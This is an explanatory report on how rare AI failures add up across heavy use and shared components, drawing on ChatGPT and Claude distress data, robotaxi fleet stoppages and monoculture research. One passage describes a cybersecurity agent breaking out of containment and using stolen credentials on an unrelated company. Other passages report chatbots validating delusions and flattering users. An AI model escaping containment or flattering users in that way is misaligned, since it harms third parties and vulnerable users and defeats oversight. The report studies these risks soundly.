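# Rare Large-Scale Failures of Widely Deployed AI Systems and the Timing of Regulation

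## What counts as a rare large-scale failure, and when regulation can act

A rare large-scale failure is a serious fault that appears in very few of an AI system's uses but still does a great deal of harm, either because people use the system so often or because a single case is so severe. Suppose an assistant gives one dangerous answer per million questions, such as saying that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. A tester who tried a few thousand questions would almost certainly miss the fault, but a company that handled a billion questions a day would give out about a thousand dangerous answers in that time. Most countries have laws about dangerous products, but much of that law applies only after somebody gets hurt. Developers therefore have to work out how to find such faults before release, and governments have to decide when to step in.

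### Failure and harm

The *failure rate* is the share of uses in which a system does something seriously wrong, in this case one in a million. *Exposure* is the number of uses, users, miles or decisions over which the failure could occur. A *rare failure* is one that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal because its rate is so low, so rarity depends on the tester's budget as well as on the system. Many well-known failures are not rare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, cites a study in which language models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A few dozen test questions would reveal a failure that common.

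Whether a failure counts as rare or large-scale depends partly on the unit used to count it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), a study of who should answer for AI harms, quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that comes to about 630,000 people. These figures measure exposure, meaning the number of vulnerable people whom a bad answer could reach, although Hilbert offers them in a discussion of how often AI fails. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often the chatbot then made things worse.

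*Failure* is what the system does, *harm* is what happens to people, and either can occur without the other. If the person who asked about the medicines reads the packet and puts them back, the assistant has failed but nobody is worse off, which safety engineers call a near miss. Harm can also occur without a failure, as when a program that schedules shop staff does exactly what its buyer wanted but leaves the staff with a different income every week. In 2023, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, proposed counting something as AI harm when somebody suffers harm, or could have, through a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. In the medicines case, that link runs through a pharmacist, a leaflet and the patient's judgement, any of which might prevent the harm or contribute to it. Tests before release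 mostly measure failures, while courts mostly deal with harms, and a low count of one does not guarantee a low count of the other.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by *severity*, meaning how bad the harm is. It was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident has harmed people, property, rights or infrastructure. A serious incident involves, for example, a death, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope. An event that could plausibly have led to an incident, such as a near miss, is a hazard. The OECD's guide to these definitions, *Name it to tame it*, adds other dimensions of harm, such as its geographic reach and whether it can recur or be reversed.

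Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of a harm's probability and severity, as does Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Neither definition includes exposure, meaning how often a system is used, so anyone who rates a risk as "unlikely" has to say over how many uses. If a popular assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any single question dangerously, it is almost certain to give at least one dangerous answer in a year.

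### The accident framing

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET policy brief, urges governments to worry about unintended harm as well as misuse. The brief predates ChatGPT and relies heavily on invented scenarios, though it also cites wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches and crashes of self-driving cars. It sorts accidents by what goes wrong in the system. In a *robustness* failure, the system malfunctions when it receives an unfamiliar input. In a *specification* failure, the system follows an instruction that leaves out something its designers cared about. In an *assurance* failure, people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs.

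Two of Arnold and Toner's points have held up well. They wrote that as AI systems spread into more settings, "even the rarest potential malfunctions are bound to occur". They also listed "systems with many instances" among the conditions that make severe accidents more likely, because a single flaw in the image recognition shared by a fleet of cars could make any of them crash.

Defining an accident as a gap between what designers wanted and what the system did can leave out causes other than technical malfunction. That definition goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applied the 2016 paper's categories to real events and found that investigators hardly ever blamed a technical malfunction alone. After two fatal crashes involving automated driving, US investigators pointed to a company's poor safety culture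 in one case and a driver's over-reliance on the automation in the other.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), CSET's later report on the subject, covers causes of this kind. It derives six mechanisms from a close study of over 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of more than 1,200. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems all involve an intention to harm. The other three are unintended. AI failures cover errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Failures of human oversight happen when the person who should catch an error does not. Integration harm comes from a working system in the wrong setting, like the staff scheduler. Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents and found AI failures in 89, more than any other mechanism. Nobody can turn this share of recorded incidents into a failure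 rate, because the database doesn't count the times the same systems ran without trouble. The database also depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents incidents that grab attention.

The report's most debatable finding is that the risk of harm has so far tracked model capability only weakly. Hoffmann's reason is that many of the recorded harms came from single-purpose systems, such as a risk score for courts or a formula for allocating home care. The evidence is a set of examples, with no calculated correlation, and older, narrower systems may simply have had longer to do damage. Still, the examples count against any rule based only on model size. Bengio and colleagues note that some current rules use the amount of training compute to decide which models need risk management, and a threshold of that sort would miss a home-care formula entirely. The pattern may also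 not last. In a more recent case described by Hilbert, a cybersecurity agent running without its safety classifiers for an evaluation did something a much less capable system could not have done. It broke out of its containment and used stolen credentials to get into an unrelated company's systems.

### Three ways for harm to become large

Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios happen to include an example of each way in which a failure can grow into a large harm.

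In one scenario, millions of people use a phone app to check their skin for cancer. The app works much less well on dark skin, and public health researchers notice thousands of extra late diagnoses only years later. This is harm by accumulation, in which many separate harms add up. Each is small for society but serious for the patient, and is easily mistaken for ordinary bad luck. Perset and Aranda worded their definition of a serious incident to allow for smaller incidents that add up. Some accumulated harm is a *standing condition*, meaning that it continues at a low level across a large population with no single event to report. Existing data capture it poorly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grades entries in the AI Incident Database on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic, rates incidents one at a time and so leaves out diffuse harms.

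In another scenario, a software update teaches a company's driverless taxis to brake when they see a human face. When city buses start carrying posters of a singer, the taxis brake suddenly beside them, causing thousands of collisions across the country. Bengio and colleagues think a single fault could also affect many users at once in healthcare, finance and education, where applications now depend on the same few general-purpose models. They acknowledge that their evidence for correlated failures among AI agents in actual use is limited.

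A single extreme event does not require many users, because one system failing on one day can cause it. In Arnold and Toner's scenario, a missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a series of launches and fires interceptors, and another country retaliates.

These forms describe how harm arrives, regardless of its cause. The skin app, like the taxis, has a single fault, but its users encounter it one at a time over several years. This makes the fault hard to notice but, once noticed, comparatively easy to correct for everyone.

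Different arguments apply to each kind of failure. For separate harms, multiplying the failure rate by exposure gives a reasonable forecast, and monitoring has a fair chance of catching the harms if somebody collects and compares the cases. For a shared fault, the same calculation can give the right average but mislead about timing, because there may be no harm for a long time and then all of it in one afternoon. Releasing a system to a small group first helps most with shared faults, if the trigger appears while the group is still small. Rollback and recall also help, because one correction can reach every copy. Counting doesn't work for a single extreme event, since there may be no earlier cases to monitor, and a recall comes too late. Arnold and Toner pointed out that checking a sample of a system's decisions might show acceptable behaviour on average but cannot give confidence about extreme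 cases. The case for acting before harm occurs is therefore strongest for extreme events, even though there is the least evidence about them.

### When regulators can act

*Ex ante* regulation imposes requirements before a product is released or before harm occurs, while *ex post* regulation applies after harm occurs. Licensing requires a company to get an authority's permission before selling or operating a system. Liability lets a court make whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it. A recall is a formal safety correction of products already in use. For software, this may just be an update.

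| Point in time | What regulators or courts can do | Ex ante or ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ban a use, or require a study of its likely effects | Ex ante |
| Testing | Demand test results, or withhold a licence until they are good enough | Ex ante |
| Release | Set conditions on who may use the system and how the company must monitor it | Ex ante |
| First harm | Receive an incident report, hear a lawsuit | Ex post |
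| Recognised pattern | Investigate, order a recall, restrict use | Ex post |
| New rule | Write requirements for later products | Ex post for people already hurt, ex ante for later users |
| Enforcement | Inspect, fine, withdraw a licence | Either, since a company can break a rule before anyone comes to harm |

According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) validates the safety of a medical technology before doctors use it, and malpractice law settles who was at fault after a patient is harmed. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists several duties that apply while a system is in use: the EU AI Act requires monitoring and serious-incident reporting for high-risk systems, the EU's data-protection law requires notice of data breaches, and a risk framework from the US standards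 institute NIST calls for continuous monitoring and a controlled way of retiring systems. The same paper notes that researchers have rarely checked whether such duties take effect when a deployed system does harm.

The two kinds of regulation also affect each other. A developer who expects lawsuits has a reason to test more carefully, so a law that applies after harm can change a design long before any harm occurs. Early approval can also weaken later remedies. Under previous FDA rules, approval of a medical device in Class III, the highest-risk category, could shield the company from some liability claims if the device later hurt someone.

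Hilbert finds that the people who understand AI systems and the people who can stop them often work in different institutions. Government evaluation institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test a model but cannot put conditions on its release or order a recall. The FDA and the US road-safety regulator have enforcement powers, but only within their own fields. Courts have broader authority, but lawsuits take years, and product liability law assumes that a defect was already there when the product left its maker, which fits poorly with a system that other companies modify after release. Hilbert would require authorisation before sale for some systems with severe consequences and leave the great majority to ordinary liability.

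Scholars disagree about where along this line most of the effort should go. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) presents the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski's case for acting early, which is that design rules can prevent a harm, while a lawsuit only compensates for it. Scherer adds that even if a finished system is hard to control, its development is no harder to direct. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some harms will get past any early check because prediction has limits. AI systems behave differently in new contexts, and some keep changing with their data, so somebody will have to compensate the victims of the harms that were missed.

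These positions conflict less than they seem to, since early rules deal with the harms people can foresee and compensation deals with the rest. The main dispute is over how much harm people cannot foresee. For rare failures it is probably a lot, because regulators who want to act early need evidence that ordinary tests seldom produce. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed.

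## How a small failure rate adds up across many uses

Two short formulas connect a failure rate with the trouble it causes. If p is the failure rate and n is the exposure, then

expected failures = p × n

This is the sum behind the medicines assistant's thousand dangerous answers a day. The other formula gives the chance of at least one failure. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, then all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

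chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, the results look like this:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

At a failure rate of one in a million, a million uses produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they produce none. If failures come in clusters, the average stays the same, but the chance of at least one failure is lower than the table shows.

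Forecasting harm also requires knowing the share of failures that hurt someone. If one in a hundred people who get a dangerous answer acts on it and falls ill, the 1,000 answers make about ten people ill each day. That share is usually the hardest of the three numbers to find.

### Repeated use and uneven risk

The formulas also work for one person, with n as the number of times that person uses the system. Panto, a software vendor, quotes an OpenAI paper that counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or 1,340 a year. If one answer in a million is dangerous, the average user has a 0.13% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in a year. Across 700 million users, that comes to more than 900,000 people a year.

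Some people use chatbots far more than average, though, which makes them more likely to encounter a rare fault. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose use of a chatbot had gone badly wrong, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Even if only half of those messages were the chatbot's replies, a fault that occurs once in a million replies would have had about a 1% chance of reaching a person with that many messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so the longer half must have contained over 90% of the messages. Teenagers' use also varies. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story that relays Reuters, OpenAI found that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. That could still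 be nearly 20,000 out of every million teenagers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often over time, so exposure per person is also growing.

The failure rate can also differ between groups. Suppose 1% of the assistant's users take several prescription medicines, and the assistant gives dangerous answers to 90 in a million of their questions, compared with 0.1 in a million for everyone else. If both groups ask equally often, the overall rate is still about one in a million. But the small group receives nine in ten of the dangerous answers, and each member has about an 11% chance of getting one within a year. Those users would learn almost nothing about their own risk if the company published only the overall rate, even though that rate is accurate.

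Failures are probably not independent here either. Someone who takes a pair of medicines that the system gets wrong may ask about it every month and get the same wrong answer each time, while most people never ask about that pair.

### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the figure Hilbert quotes. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding the two numbers would count some people twice.

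OpenAI has since updated the number of users but apparently not the rates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million and gave no new percentages. *An Echo Chamber of One* (August 2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct illness, still relied on the 2025 estimates. By December 2026, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. At the old rates, that would mean 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with indicators of suicidal planning. These are rough projections, because OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

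The weekly figures do not give a yearly total. For signs of psychosis or mania, the total could range from 560,000 people, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI points out that many of the people in these counts would have been in distress anyway, since such symptoms exist in every society. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar non-users, or follow the same people over time. The counts themselves are also unreliable, because any system that looks for something so rare will raise many false alarms. *An Echo Chamber of One* adds that the 0.07% figure can't be used to separate psychosis from delusions that developed in conversation with a chatbot, the distinction that matters most for blame.

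People who cite the figures often leave out these limits. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that reporting rules miss ongoing conditions, and they use OpenAI's 0.07% to show the scale of one such harm. Their argument may well be right, but the figure measures distress, not harm. They also include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI counted those separately.

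OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were highly likely to produce bad answers. An automated grader judged that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, which leaves 9%. OpenAI wrote that the error rates do not represent average use, so multiplying 9% by the 1.2 million to get 108,000 failures a week is invalid. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI's tools fail to direct people to help "9% of the time", but the 9% covers every departure from OpenAI's guidelines, not just a missing helpline number.

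The true number of failures could be far below 108,000, but outsiders cannot work it out from what OpenAI has published. The company said its update cut unwanted responses about suicide and self-harm in real use by about 65%, but it gave no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so even a published rate would depend on whose judgement counted as correct. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Reporting a relative improvement without a baseline fits this warning.

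*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from people who linked a mental health harm to a chatbot, about half of them first-hand and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Reviewers found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the false belief. Four accounts mentioned a death by suicide. About a third mentioned earlier mental illness, but only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis, which is slight evidence against the idea that the people affected were already psychotic before they used the chatbots. OpenAI's estimates measure exposure but don't count harms, and the survey's cases can't be combined with them to give a rate, because the respondents came forward themselves and nobody knows how many users they represent.

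### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring a failure rate because they graded what the assistant did as well as the user's state. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant they studied. The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

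The grades measured what the researchers call *disempowerment potential*, which has three kinds. In *reality distortion*, the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs. In *value judgement distortion*, the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant, and in *action distortion*, the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe grade, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, for example, or supply made-up information. The severe rates for the other two kinds were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Those cases are harder to call failures because the grade depends mainly on how much the user delegates.

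Sharma and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The rate again varies widely, here by topic. The rate of moderate and severe cases, counting all three kinds, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers.

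The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed that they had adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values, and they often said they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because most users with distorted beliefs kept believing them, and someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

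The order of magnitude of the 0.076% rate is more believable than its exact value. When the researchers compared the grader with human raters, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of the human grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, and a rate this low could change a lot if the grader often made that mistake. Sharma and colleagues also caution against treating their results as precise. The rate applies only to Claude as it was in one week of 2025.

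The finding that the problem grew over time comes from a different dataset. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. In that sample, moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, which suggests that the models were not the only cause. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Another possibility is that fewer people rated ordinary mistakes as Claude improved, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. It is therefore unclear whether the trend also exists in general use.

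Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. A company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores to find this failure would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

### What a net benefit settles

A developer can accept all of these numbers and still argue that its product does more good than harm. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) argues along these lines that access, together with protections, is critical for teenagers because nearly nine in ten of those on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. Neither this figure, which counts uses, nor the 0.07%, which counts distress, measures how the chatbot affected the people concerned. Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much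 improvement in schoolwork offsets one suicide.

The defence is easier to test when the harm prevented and the harm caused are of the same kind. Suppose that 10 million people take several medicines each, and that 1,000 of them die every year from bad combinations. An assistant that checks prescriptions prevents 400 of those deaths each year, but it also wrongly reassures 50 people who die and would have lived without it. Deaths fall from 1,000 to 650 a year.

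If the only choice is between this assistant and none, and every life counts equally, the net figure settles the matter in favour of release. There is also a good reply to the complaint that the 50 never agreed to be sacrificed. Before anyone knows who will be unlucky, each person's yearly risk of death falls from 100 in a million to 65 in a million, so everybody has a reason to want the assistant. But that reply works only if the new risk is spread evenly. Suppose instead that all 50 deaths occur among 200,000 people who take one uncommon drug:

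| Group | People | Deaths without the assistant | Deaths with it | Risk per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the uncommon drug | 200,000 | 20 | 62 | rises from 100 to 310 |
| Everybody else | 9.8 million | 980 | 588 | falls from 100 to 60 |
| Total | 10 million | 1,000 | 650 | falls from 100 to 65 |

The total is the same as before, but one group's risk has tripled, and its members have no reason to accept this. The table also shows that if the assistant declined to answer questions about the uncommon drug, deaths in that group would return to 20 and the total would drop to 608. Comparing the assistant with no assistant can't justify the 42 deaths that this restriction would avoid, because the company could also have chosen the restriction.

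The defence still has some force. If the company withdrew the assistant for a year while it looked for the fault, 350 more people would die than if the assistant had stayed in use. A net benefit is therefore a good reason to allow a system on the market, but a poor reason not to repair it, restrict it or compensate the families of the people it killed. The argument also depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the assistant. Nobody can identify the 400 people it saved, and a slightly different estimate would change the result. Robotaxi companies face the same difficulty when they compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

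The figure of 650 deaths also does not account for a shared fault. A faulty update that gave every user the same wrong dose on the same morning could wipe out several years of benefit.

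## Why many copies of a system can fail at once

Clustering leaves the average number of failures unchanged but raises the variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average. For n copies of a system, each with a failure rate of p over some period such as a day,

variance of total failures = n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if one copy's failure has no bearing on another's, and 1 if the two always fail together or not at all. Each copy adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies adds ρ·p(1 − p). A million copies form nearly a trillion such pairs, so even a tiny ρ has a large effect.

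Suppose there are a million copies and p is 1 in 10,000 per day. The average is 100 failures a day in every row of this table. The last column gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation ρ | If one copy fails, chance that another given copy fails that day | Standard deviation of the daily total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 10,000 | about 100 |
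| 0.01 | about 1 in 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | certain | about 10,000 |

If failures are independent, between 70 and 130 copies fail on nearly every day. If all copies fail together or not at all, none fail on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and all million fail on the remaining day, which comes about once in 27 years. The second row may be the most worrying. There, the chance that a copy fails on a day when another has failed rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000. A tester who compared copies two at a time would hardly notice that rise, but it makes the standard deviation of daily failures ten times larger.

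Hospitals across a country can staff for 100 extra patients a day, but they can't keep a million beds free for 27 years. Once the beds run out, each injury does more harm than it would on an ordinary day. Courts hear most claims one by one, so the last of a million claimants could wait for decades, and the company may have no money left by then. An insurer that covers independent failures can charge enough for 100 claims a day and hold a reserve for a few dozen more. Selling more policies also makes its business steadier. With 100 million copies, the standard deviation of daily claims falls from 10% of the average to 1%. If the copies all fail together, it stays at about 100 times the average however many policies the insurer sells.

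### Where the correlation comes from

The simplest reason many copies fail at once is that they run identical software. They share every fault, so an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too. The failures still spread out over time if different users encounter that input on different days, as with Arnold and Toner's skin-cancer app.

A simultaneous update removes much of that spread because every copy acquires the fault at about the same time. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the best-known example, which did not involve AI, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024 that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

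Products from different companies may depend on the same supplier, such as a cloud service, or on the same base model, a general-purpose model that each company adapts for its own use. A hospital that buys a second triage tool as a backup gains little if both tools run on the same base model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research supporting the idea that systems with shared components tend to reject the same people.

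Systems that share no components can still fail together if their training data is similar. If a mistaken belief about a drug is common on the public internet, rival companies' models trained on that text may all repeat it.

An outside event can trigger a fault that the copies already have. A power cut or a heatwave, for example, can put every copy in a region into an unfamiliar situation within the same hour. A very large failure on a single day usually needs both a shared weakness and something that exposes it everywhere at once.

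### Two robotaxi fleets that stopped

San Francisco had both on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the remote workers could handle them, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

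Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops, some of which had ordinary causes such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 manual retrievals. It also wrote in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

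The software in each car did roughly what its designers intended. The cars got stuck at the same time because they all relied on the same pool of remote workers, which had about 70 people according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. A shared pool can become overloaded with little warning. Suppose the workers can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes each new request has to wait three minutes. Waymo said its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages, but that was poor evidence that it would work in a bigger blackout with a bigger fleet. Stalled cars could also cause more stalls. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

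*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, so the cars obstructed emergency services when the city had the least capacity to spare. The agency acknowledges that its records can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. It also believes the records miss many incidents, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

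A similar stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads, according to a police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were trapped on elevated roads for up to two hours. Police recorded no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stalled ones.

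Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news story, blames a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud service, after which each car followed its "minimum risk" rule and stopped where it was. If that account is right, a shared supplier caused the stoppage without any outside disaster. Stopping is sensible for one car that loses its connection, but it creates a new danger when a hundred cars do it at once on a city's main roads.

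The fault at Baidu also affected its competitors, because the Chinese government stopped issuing new licences for autonomous cars to any company, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Permits resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). 凤凰网 describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when the connection is unstable or remote help fails.

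### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking, while the human evaluators make independent errors. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

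Their theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the person at the top of either list must be better, on average, than the person in second place on that list. A firm that chooses second then benefits from having its own list, because it often gets its own first choice instead of the second choice on a shared list. The other condition is that a firm does better when its rival's list is less accurate, because the rival then more often leaves a good candidate behind.

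When both conditions hold, an algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators can leave two firms worse off. Suppose both firms start with human evaluators. If firm B switches to the algorithm, it takes the best candidate more often, and firm A's average hire gets worse. If the algorithm is just accurate enough that A would now do equally well with either method, A can't recover its loss by switching too. By symmetry, once both firms have switched, both are worse off than when they started. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other does, but both would still hire better people if neither used it.

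The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators makes up for the lost independence, and under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing does no harm or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

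The argument also depends on rivalry, since two firms can't hire the same person. Diagnosis doesn't have this rivalry because two hospitals can both be correct. If both adopt a more accurate diagnostic model, their average result improves, but they now make mistakes on the same cases, so a patient who seeks a second opinion at the other hospital may get the same wrong diagnosis.

### Mistakes shared by different companies' models

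Buying from different suppliers would solve much of this problem if their models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's HELM project (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

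Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM a shared company added only about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even after allowing for a shared company. This suggests that better models will not be more independent.

Some of the agreement could have innocent explanations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so good models may choose the same nearly correct answer. An error in the answer key would also produce agreement, because accurate models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. The 60% is also not the ρ in the variance formula, because it leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong.

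Jo (2026) objects more generally, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that any claim that models agree too much assumes a baseline for how much independent models would agree. The conclusion can change drastically with that baseline and with the choice of models and questions. For example, hard questions make many models fail together even if the models have nothing else in common.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Zero is the wrong baseline for these figures, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who knew nothing and guessed independently would also have correlated errors. If half the events happened and their guesses had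 a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the correlation would be 0.8.

The evidence for shared mistakes is therefore good, but their extent is uncertain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reasonably concludes that a different company name or architecture is weak evidence that two models fail independently. An auditor should compare how the models behave and check whether they fail on the same cases. Shared mistakes also matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

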